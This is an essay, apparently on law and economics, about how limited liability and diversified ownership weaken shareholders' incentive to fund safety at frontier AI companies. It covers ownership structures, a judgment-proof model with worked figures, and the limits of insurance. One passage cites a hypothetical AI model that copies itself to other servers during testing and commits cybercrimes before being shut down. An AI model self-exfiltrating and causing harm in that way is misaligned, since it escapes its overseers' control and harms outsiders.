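# Limited liability, diversified investors and catastrophic risk from AI companies

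## What is limited liability, and who owns the frontier AI companies?

Limited liability is the rule that a shareholder can lose the money invested in a company but does not owe the company's debts. It covers the owners of nearly all large business corporations, including frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies warn that their products could do enormous damage. Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock-market listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A disaster of that size would cost far more than any company could pay, and its investors would not owe the difference. Whether this leads them to accept too much risk depends on how much they stand to lose and how much say they have in the company's decisions.

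### Equity, debt and accidents

Companies raise most of their money by selling shares or by borrowing. Shares, also called equity, give the buyer part of whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, and usually a vote. A lender is promised a fixed sum and has to be paid before the shareholders get anything. A company can also owe money to people it never dealt with. If it wrongfully injures someone or damages their property, it has committed a tort, and the victim can sue for damages.

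Suppose an owner puts $100 into a new company, which then causes an accident that does $1,000 of harm. A court can order the company to pay the full $1,000, but the company has only $100, so the victims collect that and the company goes bankrupt. The owner loses $100, and the victims, or the insurers and public services that help them, bear the other $900. Without limited liability, the victims could pursue the owner's house and savings for the $900. Limited liability caps the owner's loss at the $100 invested, even if the harm comes to $10 million, while the owner still keeps all the profits of a good year. This cap on losses is called a truncated downside. The company is called judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it causes.

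Limited liability protects shareholders, but the company itself is still liable to the full extent of its assets. Managers can also be personally liable for wrongs in which they actively take part, as Carney (1998) notes in *Limited Liability*, a survey of the legal and economic literature. Courts occasionally hold the owners liable too, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Having little capital is not enough on its own to make an American court do this, according to LoPucki in *Against Limited Liability*, and no general law requires companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. LoPucki, a law professor who wants to abolish limited liability for torts, also points out that a parent company is a shareholder like any other. A large corporation can put a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary, take the profits out as dividends and leave the subsidiary with the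 liability if something goes wrong.

Lenders also risk finding that the company has nothing left to pay them, but they can charge for that risk. Suppose the company wants to borrow $50 for a year, and the lender sees a one-in-ten chance of a ruinous accident that would leave nothing to repay the loan. The lender breaks even on average if it asks for about $55.60 at the end of the year. It can also demand collateral or refuse to lend. The higher interest comes out of the owner's profits, so the owner pays for the lender's risk. Carney reports that scholars generally agree on this point.

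A bystander whom the company injures by accident made no such bargain. Bystanders usually do not know the company exists and cannot ask for a higher price in advance, so nobody compensates them for the risk that the company cannot pay. Customers and employees fall somewhere in between, because they have contracts but may know little about the danger. Carney adds that lenders who want their money back may press a company to be careful, which also benefits potential accident victims without their having to pay for it. How much this helps depends on how much the company borrows.

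### A rule older than mass accident claims

In the Italian city-states of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, outside investors who backed merchants could lose only what they had put in. Limited liability became the normal rule for large companies in the nineteenth century. France provided it for one form of joint-stock company in 1807. In the United States, as Carney recounts, the New England states at first made shareholders liable for company debts, then adopted limited liability one after another between 1816 and 1847, largely because neighbouring states offered manufacturers better terms. Britain's Parliament followed in 1855 and 1856. There were exceptions, notably in California and in American banking, where shareholders could be liable for more than they had invested until the 1930s.

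The Victorians who debated the change were thinking about debts to suppliers and lenders. Opponents feared speculation and fraudulent share promotions, and Adam Smith had earlier worried that managers would grow lazy with other people's money. Hardly anyone was considering a company that might injure thousands of strangers at once. LoPucki stresses that US states adopted limited liability to attract businesses or to avoid losing them, well before tort liability expanded in the 1960s and 1970s, and concludes that nobody ever weighed the rule against the harms to which it now applies. That is a fair reading of the chronology, but it doesn't show that legislators would have decided differently. A later episode in Carney's survey suggests that large tort claims can strengthen the demand for limited liability. When American law and accounting firms faced catastrophic claims after the collapse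 of the savings-and-loan banks, they rapidly switched to legal forms that protected their partners.

### Spreading the risk

Diversification gives shareholders a second form of protection. An investor with $100 in one company loses all of it if the company fails, but an investor who has spread the $100 evenly across a hundred companies loses only $1. This removes idiosyncratic risk, the risk of events that affect one company, such as a failed product, a crooked executive or a ruinous lawsuit. It doesn't protect against systematic risk, the risk of events that affect the whole market, such as a deep recession or a major war. An AI accident could be either kind of event. If it bankrupted one developer but left the rest of the economy unharmed, a diversified fund would lose little, whereas a catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would affect every holding in the fund.

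Many of the investors in frontier AI are diversified. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to return little and a few to earn many times what the others lose. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, have joined the larger private funding rounds. Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI. Pension and index funds hold shares in nearly every listed company. The developers' founders and employees, by contrast, may have a large part of their wealth in one company's shares.

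### Who has paid for frontier AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. By the time the sale closed on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic 2026). The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. At the same time, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft and five chip and memory suppliers, including Nvidia. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by the time of its October filing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). The company received about $118 billion from the public and private sales together, more than four-fifths of that earlier total.

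The largest outside owners are hyperscalers, the very large cloud-computing companies. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to final prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The underwriters' option to buy extra shares dilutes both figures slightly. The two companies had invested a combined $51 billion or so, for stakes worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has notes, a form of loan, that can convert into shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but the terms bar conversion when its stake is above 12 percent, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing.

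OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit at the top. In October 2025 the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the operating business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation holds 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Microsoft also reported a stake of about 27 percent, counting securities that could convert into ordinary shares, in its filing for the end of 2025, as summarised by Game Industry Library (2026). It had by then paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the same date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Any shares OpenAI has issued since would reduce these percentages.

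Other developers are part of larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta builds its models in-house, so investing in either also means investing in an advertising business. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, so a SpaceX filing revealed a contract for computing power between xAI and Anthropic, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

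These holdings overlap a good deal. Google develops its own frontier models and owns more than an eighth of Anthropic, a competitor. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone with an ordinary index fund probably owns a little of most frontier AI companies, directly or through the hyperscalers.

### Who holds the votes

Owning shares in these companies often brings little power over them. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

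| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
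| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' single share decides that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust has up to five members, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic tells buyers of the public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Outside investors had slightly more say before the IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists one director elected by the holders of voting preferred shares, a seat that no longer exists.

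The founders' share also has limits. Lichtenberg reports that it follows the split among the Class A votes if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, and that it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together, which would make the trust's majority on the board less secure than it looks.

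The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, although Microsoft owns a stake of about the same size. Alphabet and Meta use an older device, dual-class stock, in which insiders hold shares that carry far more votes than the shares outsiders can buy. Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold shares with ten votes each, which give them control with a minority of the equity. This arrangement is no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

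Not everyone with voting power at these companies owns shares whose losses are capped by limited liability. Anthropic's trustees own no stake, so any mistakes they make about risk must have another cause. Anthropic's co-founders hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta and a very large fortune in its stock. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

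### How investors can affect safety

Investors' tolerance for risk can affect safety only through their votes, the capital they supply, the share price and the stock that companies use to pay their staff, because investors do not decide how a company tests its models or when it releases them. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust have left outside investors almost no influence through votes, so a pension fund that wanted the company to be more cautious, or less, could not elect any directors.

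Anthropic's funding is harder to insulate from investor pressure. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs its investors to remain willing to fund it. The hyperscalers also have leverage as suppliers, because their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

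The share price affects a company more slowly. When it falls, the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and its founders and staff become poorer. If investors think safety work costs money without earning them a return, they will pay less for a company that does a lot of it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its stock. Investors would pay more for a cautious company if they thought an accident was likely to cost them money.

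Engineers and managers who receive shares as part of their pay gain when the share price rises, and limited liability protects them as shareholders just as it protects a venture fund. They are usually much less diversified, though. If a lawsuit destroyed the company, an index fund would lose a small fraction of its portfolio, but a long-serving employee might lose their job and most of their savings.

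## Why would limited liability make shareholders want too little safety?

The cap on shareholders' losses also limits how much they gain from preventing a disaster. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility would treat it the same as one that did $100 million. It might therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

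### The model

The model has one company, one possible accident and victims who cannot protect themselves. The company chooses how much to spend on safety, x. Spending more lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, L, and the law requires the company to pay for all of it.

Society bears the cost of both the precautions and the harm, so it wants the level of spending that minimises

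x + p(x)·L

Shareholders also pay for the precautions, but they can lose no more than the value of their stake, E. They want to minimise

x + p(x)·min(L, E)

where min(L, E) is the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the problem in this compact form, with different letters. If the stake is at least as large as the harm, the two expressions are identical and shareholders want as much safety as society does. If the stake is smaller, they want less.

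How much less depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, which the model leaves open. A convenient choice is p(x) = p0·e^(−kx), where p0 is the chance of disaster with no safety spending and k measures how effective the spending is. An extra dollar then reduces expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) by k·p0·L·e^(−kx) dollars. Society should keep spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

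x = ln(k·p0·L)/k

Shareholders make the same calculation with E in place of L, and stop at

x = ln(k·p0·E)/k

Putting these back into p(x) gives a remaining risk of 1/(kL) at society's optimum and 1/(kE) at the shareholders' optimum, so the shareholders' optimum has L/E times as much risk. If the harm is ten times the shareholders' stake, they will accept ten times as much risk as is best for society.

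Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the shares are worth $1 trillion, and the chance of disaster if the company does nothing to prevent it, p0, is 2 percent. Let k be 0.5 per $1 billion, so that each extra $1 billion spent on safety removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p0 or k for an AI company.

| | Society's choice | Shareholders' choice |
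|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $9.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Remaining chance of disaster | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Part of expected harm that shareholders bear | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Safety spending plus all expected harm | $11.2 billion | $24.6 billion |

The shareholders save $4.6 billion by stopping early. This adds $18 billion to the expected harm, but they bear only $1.8 billion of the increase.

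### What the result depends on

The tenfold gap in risk depends on the shape of p(x), but not on p0 or k. If safety were ten times cheaper, society would want $1.4 billion spent and shareholders $0.9 billion, and the shareholders' choice would still leave ten times as much risk. If risk instead fell in inverse proportion to spending, so that halving the risk always meant doubling the budget, the gap would be the square root of L/E, or about three. In the worked example, shareholders with less than $100 billion at stake would want no safety spending at all, because even the first dollar spent would reduce their expected loss by less than a dollar.

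The model assumes an accident of fixed size, but real precautions often make accidents smaller instead of rarer. Shareholders have no financial reason to pay for a reduction in damage that is entirely above the most they can lose. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, imagines a nuclear operator with $100 million in assets. Its shareholders would lose the same amount in a $120 million disaster as in a $120 billion one, so a containment system that turned the larger disaster into the smaller one would be worth nothing to them. But a trillion-dollar company pays in full for a $50 million accident, so the model gives no reason to expect carelessness about ordinary accidents of that kind.

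The calculation also assumes that victims can prove their case and that managers do what shareholders want. It assumes that shareholders care only about the average return on this one company, and that the disaster would not harm them personally or reduce the value of their other holdings. It does not measure shareholders' total losses, since a share price can collapse for reasons other than a lawsuit.

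*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts a point the economist Randolph Beard made in 1990. If a company expects to lose all its assets to victims after an accident, precautions cost its owners less, because some of the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to the victims. In theory, a company with few assets could even spend too much on safety. Shavell replies that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. In the worked example, accounting for it changes the shareholders' preferred safety budget of $4.6 billion by only about $5 million.

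Victims who are also customers have some protection that the model leaves out, because they can stop buying. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, therefore expects liability to matter most for accidents that hurt outsiders. His example is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers could not have foreseen this and switched to another company.

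### The right to walk away

Finance theory describes the shareholders' position as a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) explains that shares in an indebted company can be viewed as a call option on its assets, with the debt as the price. If the assets are worth more than the debt, the shareholders pay it and keep the difference. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders leave them to the lenders. Likewise, if a damages award exceeds the value of the company, the shareholders can hand the company to its victims and owe nothing more.

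In the 2026 paper *Of Equitable Liability*, Valaquenta treats the same protection as a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which protects its holder against a fall in value. Whenever the harm exceeds the company's resources, this option covers the difference, and shareholders get it without paying a premium. In the worked example, it would pay out $9 trillion after a disaster. The protection is worth $1.8 billion on average at society's level of safety and $18 billion at the shareholders' level. An insurer charging a fair price would therefore charge the less careful company an extra $16.2 billion, about three and a half times what the company saved by cutting safety.

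Options become more valuable when outcomes vary more, so limited liability can make an otherwise pointless gamble attractive. Simkovic starts with an investment that has a 90 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $900 million. On average it earns nothing. Multiplying both outcomes by five, to a $500 million gain or a $4.5 billion loss, leaves the average at zero. But an investor whose entire fortune is $900 million can lose no more than that, so for that investor the larger gamble is worth $360 million on average.

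Now suppose the business needs only $100 million of capital and the investor puts it in a limited liability company. The most the investor can lose falls to $100 million, and the average gain rises to $440 million. The business is no more productive than before, so the extra $80 million comes from whoever bears the rest of the loss. The investor could not have paid more than $900 million even without limited liability, so limited liability lowers an existing cap on the investor's losses.

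### Too many hazardous companies, and too little money in them

So far we have assumed that the company already exists and only has to choose its safety budget. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) consider how the same incentive affects earlier decisions, such as whether to start the company and how to finance it.

A hazardous business can be worth owning even when society would be better off without it. In the worked example, safety spending and the shareholders' part of the expected harm come to $6.6 billion, so a company that expected to earn $8 billion before those costs would go ahead. But even with the right precautions, the full cost would be $11.2 billion. Limited liability therefore leads to too much investment in dangerous industries, separately from its effect on how carefully each company operates.

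That comparison counts only the company's earnings, but other people may also benefit from the business. Hou (2023), in a draft paper titled *Limited Liability: Playing It Safe or Going Big?*, builds a model in which these benefits can justify limited liability. Making a company pay for all the harm it does leads it to take more care, but also raises the cost of each unit it produces, so it produces less. If customers and workers gain a lot from that output, losing some of it can be worse than the accidents that full liability would prevent. The argument is strongest for a monopoly and weakens as competitors enter, because competition already pushes output close to the efficient level. A few AI developers competing for the same customers fall between these cases, so limited liability could be justified or unjustified for them under this model.

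Limited liability can make an individual company either too small or too large. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a small taxi firm considering another cab. The owner has a reason to buy it because he will not bear the full cost of its accidents, but people injured by the firm's other cabs could seize it. They expect the risk of seizure usually to matter more, leaving the industry with too many firms that are each too small. A company with a small chance of a catastrophe like the Bhopal gas leak may instead grow too large, particularly if the risk rises faster than output as it expands. A frontier AI company resembles the Bhopal case more than the taxi firm, although nobody has established how its accident risk changes with scale.

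Debt makes the incentives worse. Under American bankruptcy law, lenders who hold collateral collect before tort victims, and other lenders share what remains with the victims in proportion to their claims. Suppose the owners of the trillion-dollar company replace half of their own money with secured loans, and the assets keep their value after the disaster. The lenders recover their $500 billion, the victims get the other $500 billion, and the shareholders have only half as much to lose. Their preferred safety budget falls from $4.6 billion to $3.2 billion, and the remaining risk doubles to 0.4 percent. Part of the gain from borrowing comes at the victims' expense, so companies have a reason to borrow more than they otherwise would.

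Lenders who stand to lose money will charge for the risk, as Carney's survey noted, but they worry only about losses up to the amount of the loan. Simkovic gives the example of a company financed with $50 million of equity and $50 million of debt. The shareholders worry about the first $50 million of losses and the lenders about the next $50 million, but neither has a reason to worry about losses beyond $100 million.

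Owners can also take money out before the victims come forward. Hansmann and Kraakman note that some products and manufacturing processes do harm that becomes visible only years later, when the company may already have sold its assets and dissolved. State law commonly lets claimants pursue the former shareholders for three to five years after that, up to the amount the shareholders received, but a disease can take longer to appear. A company can achieve much the same thing while staying open. Dividends, share buybacks, interest and high salaries all move money earned in good years to people from whom later victims usually can't recover it, and Simkovic compares these payments to a one-way valve. This would matter more for a mature AI developer with large profits and a harm that took years to emerge than for a young one that is still raising more money than it earns.

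### When the law asks only for reasonable care

The calculations above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Much accident law instead uses negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less than due care, the amount of precaution the law requires.

A negligence rule gives a partly judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, another dollar of safety spending only makes a payment slightly less likely, whereas under negligence, the dollar that brings the company up to the standard removes its liability altogether. Shavell proves that, under negligence, a company will therefore take full care once its assets reach a certain level, which is lower than the harm it could do.

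However, a negligence rule does not secure due care when a company's assets are far below the harm. In the worked example, due care means spending the $9.2 billion that is best for society, and a company that does so has no further cost. A company that ignores the standard spends $4.6 billion and faces expected damages of $2 billion. Its shareholders prefer negligence because the total is only $6.6 billion. With these formulas, they switch to due care when their stake reaches about 37 percent of the harm, or $3.7 trillion. With $4 trillion at stake, shareholders would accept spending the full $9.2 billion under negligence but would want to spend only $7.4 billion under strict liability.

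A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking can reverse when precautions cost money, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence. This is Beard's complication, and in the worked example it is too small to change the order. A larger problem is that a court applying the negligence rule has to know what due care is. For AI, it would have to decide whether $9.2 billion was required or $5 billion was enough, and the industry has no settled answer. Negligence also does not reduce excessive entry. A company that always meets the standard never pays for its accidents, so its owners have no reason to consider whether the business was worth the remaining risk.

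### Where are the unpaid victims?

Critics of this argument say the problem it describes hardly ever occurs. Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, calls limited liability "a phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. On this view, insurers, lenders, directors and officers all want the company to be able to pay its debts, and in protecting themselves they also protect potential victims. Schley adds that if limited liability let owners push costs onto strangers, share prices in California should have risen when the state introduced it, but they did not.

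On the other side, Simkovic cites an estimate that American businesses may shift about $4.3 trillion a year in costs onto other people, more than a fifth of national output in 2017. The estimate is an inflation-adjusted version of a $2.6 trillion total for 1994, which the accountant Ralph Estes compiled from published estimates and some of his own. Nearly half of Estes's total, $1.2 trillion, is for price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising, which Simkovic concedes may stretch the idea of a cost shifted to outsiders. Workplace cancer and air pollution account for another $500 billion. The total doesn't measure the cost of limited liability, because it covers every kind of business, including those whose owners have no limited liability, and doesn't separate out losses that went unpaid because a company ran out of money. Simkovic also cites a smaller tally of about $900 billion, but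 it doesn't measure that cost either, and it is hardly independent because it contains the same figure for workplace cancer.

The better reply is that limited liability can do harm without a bankruptcy. Simkovic argues that victims and regulators may accept less, or never sue, when they see that a full award would ruin the company. This is plausible, but such cases are hard to count. The California evidence dates from the early twentieth century, when companies had much less to fear from injury claims, so a small effect on share prices then is weak evidence about a company facing mass claims now.

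Large companies have also gone bankrupt and left their victims undercompensated. Manville, an American manufacturer, concealed the dangers of its asbestos for decades and filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,500 lawsuits against it. Hou reports that a compensation fund of over $2 billion was, by 2019, paying successful claimants only 5.1 percent of the value of their claims. One case doesn't show that the problem is common, and Schley is probably right that most people injured by large companies collect from a solvent defendant or its insurer.

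The insurers and lenders in Schley's account are much less help with catastrophes, because their own losses are capped too. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payout on any one claim. Shareholders would also have little reason to buy more insurance. In the worked example, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards harm that shareholders would never have to pay for.

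Trout, more moderate than Schley, accepts the theory but argues that other pressures on frontier AI companies matter more. Developers race for market share, they cannot keep the benefits of safety research to themselves, and their founders tend to be overconfident. These pressures could all lead to too little safety even if shareholders were liable for everything. However, Trout judges whether a developer is judgment-proof by whether it could pay a liability of about $20 billion, a figure chosen because insurers could feasibly cover most of it. The largest technology companies could easily pay that much, but this doesn't show how much their shareholders would want to spend on preventing a disaster hundreds of times larger.

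The small number of past victims is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a hundred companies each run the shareholders' preferred 0.2 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of harm. If the risks are independent, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the companies has a disaster. Yet together they impose $2 trillion of expected harm, ten times as much as if each had spent what society wanted on safety.

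## How large must an AI disaster be before shareholders stop paying for it?

The worked example used a single figure, $1 trillion, for the shareholders' stake, but at a real AI company two sums matter. Shareholders can lose no more than the market value of their shares, while victims can receive at most the company's collectible assets, meaning what they could actually obtain from it after the disaster. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, close to Anthropic's value when it listed, shareholders could lose the full amount while victims collected less than a seventh of it.

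### Cash and expected profits

The two sums differ because most of an AI company's value is profit that investors expect it to earn in future. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An earlier funding round had valued the company at $965 billion (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026), and its value had risen by roughly $785 billion by the time it listed. The November share sales accounted for about $118 billion of that increase. The rest came mainly from investors' higher expectations, which a disaster could reverse. Shareholders would bear that loss in full, but none of the money would go to victims.

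Anthropic has an unusual amount of cash. Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Mowshowitz puts the total at $131 billion. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more at the end of June (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Adding the $118 billion to Tully's figure gives about $240 billion, ignoring whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

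Victims would find few other assets to sell. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, although Tully reports that it now plans to buy the chips for some data centres. Its trained models might be worth a lot to a competitor, or nothing if governments banned their use.

Victims would also have to share the $240 billion with the suppliers to whom Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion. Tully found that 70 percent of the $630 billion in seven of these contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers. A bankrupt company can reject such contracts, but the suppliers can then claim damages and, like lenders without collateral, share what is left with the victims. Suppliers have to subtract what they can earn by renting the computers to someone else, so their claims might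 be fairly small after a disaster that ruined one developer and very large after one that ended demand for AI.

### Paying victims in shares

If the business survives, victims can also collect some of its future profits. When a company owes its victims more than it can pay, an American bankruptcy court can approve a plan that cancels or dilutes the old shares and gives new ones to a trust for the victims. The trust pays claims by selling the shares or collecting dividends.

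Johns-Manville, the bankrupt asbestos manufacturer, is the best-known example. Under a plan that took effect in 1988, the victims' trust received half of the company's common stock, rights that could raise its holding to 80 percent, bonds, and a claim on up to a fifth of the company's profits. The company went on making insulation and roofing, and when Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001, the trust sold its shares for roughly $1.5 billion. Much of the victims' money therefore came from a business that kept running. The money still fell far short of the claims, so by 2019 claimants were getting 5.1 percent of the value of their claims.

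Manville could recover because it had other products that people still wanted. An AI company may have only one kind of product, and that product may have caused the disaster. Customers could leave, regulators could order the company to stop, and engineers whose shares had become worthless could join a competitor. A narrower accident, such as a fault in one model that the company could withdraw, would leave victims a much more valuable company to own.

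### Three disasters

Let A be the company's cash, F the value of its expected future profits, and s the fraction of F that survives the disaster. Leaving the suppliers aside for the moment, the most that victims can collect is

A + s·F

If the company is liable for harm of H, its shareholders lose

min(A + F, H + (1 − s)·F)

The second term in the brackets adds the damages to the future profits that the disaster destroys. Shareholders have lost everything once H reaches A + s·F. With $240 billion in cash and $1.51 trillion in expected profits, that happens at $1.75 trillion if all of the expected profits survive, at about $1 trillion if half do, and at $240 billion if none do. The prospect of losing customers therefore gives shareholders a stronger reason to prevent a disaster, but it also lowers the level of harm above which they pay nothing more.

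The table applies this to three sizes of disaster. In the column for a collapse, there are no future profits, and suppliers claim an illustrative $200 billion alongside the victims.

| Harm | Victims receive if the business survives | Victims receive if it collapses | Shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $48 billion | $50 billion if it survives, $1.75 trillion if it collapses |
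| $500 billion | $500 billion | $171 billion | $500 billion if it survives, $1.75 trillion if it collapses |
| $5 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $231 billion | $1.75 trillion in either case |

A $50 billion disaster would be somewhat smaller than the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP about $65 billion. The company could pay from its cash and would probably survive. Shareholders would bear the whole cost, about 3 percent of the value of their shares, plus whatever the company lost in future business. Limited liability therefore does little to weaken their incentive to prevent such a disaster.

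After a $500 billion disaster, the company would have to find another $260 billion. It could raise this by selling new shares or giving shares to the victims, but only if investors still expected it to make large profits. In that case, the old shareholders would pay for everything. If the business collapsed instead, they would lose more than three times as much as if it had survived, yet victims would still go without $329 billion and suppliers would lose about $131 billion.

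A $5 trillion disaster would cost about a sixth of what the American economy produces in a year. Victims would be $3.25 trillion short even if they received the entire company at its old value, which would be unlikely to survive the disaster. If the business collapsed, they would get less than 5 cents on the dollar, slightly below the rate Manville's victims were paid in 2019. The remaining $4.8 trillion would fall on the victims, on any insurers whose policies covered them, and on taxpayers if governments chose to help.

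These figures assume that a court holds the company liable for all of the harm. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals or power stations, the court might hold the company liable for only part of the damage, or for none. Shareholders might then pay little even if the company could afford to pay for all of it.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could compensate victims even if the company failed, but Anthropic warns investors not to count on it for the largest losses. The company says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic says its existing policies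 "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The warning is plausible for the larger disasters in the table, because American property and casualty insurers have somewhat more than $1 trillion of capital between them, and it has to support every other policy they have sold.

Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It is unclear how much Anthropic is paying from its own funds, according to EconoFact. The settlement came to less than a thousandth of $1.75 trillion, so it hardly affected shareholders. The shortfall is also weak evidence about insurance for accidents, because claims over copied books differ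 in kind from claims for injuries or damaged property. Sellers also mentions uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses whatever the amount. If a disaster triggered them, the resulting claims would compete with those of the victims.

Trout reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups and a few specialist insurers offer separate cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers also hesitated to cover cyberattacks in the 2010s, and Semafor reports that they largely adapted by raising prices, narrowing their cover and collecting better data. But the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and even then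 insurers had no good way to check how careful their customers were. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would run into the shortage of AI cover.

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its lawsuits might require. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, which is known as self-insurance. This does not increase investors' liability, because they have already given the company the money and victims could have claimed it anyway. A reserve helps victims only if it stops the company from spending the money first, or if its terms prevent other creditors from taking it. Such protection could matter at Anthropic, whose payments to suppliers could leave it with much less cash by the time of a disaster.

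### Building AI in-house or owning a minority stake

A developer's victims can collect more if the developer is part of a larger business. If Google's Gemini models caused $500 billion of harm and Google were liable, the profits from its search advertising would be available to victims even if nobody wanted to use Gemini again. Much the same is true of Meta's advertising business. The exception is a parent that has put its AI work into a small subsidiary, so how much victims can collect depends on which company in the group built and sold the model.

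A hyperscaler that buys a minority stake in a developer risks far less than one that builds the model itself. Suppose it owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1.75 trillion. If the developer causes $500 billion of harm and survives, the hyperscaler's stake loses about $50 billion in value. If the developer collapses, the hyperscaler loses $175 billion, and it would lose the same amount in a $5 trillion disaster. If it had built the same model itself, it would have owed the full $500 billion for the smaller disaster and could have lost everything it owned in the larger one.

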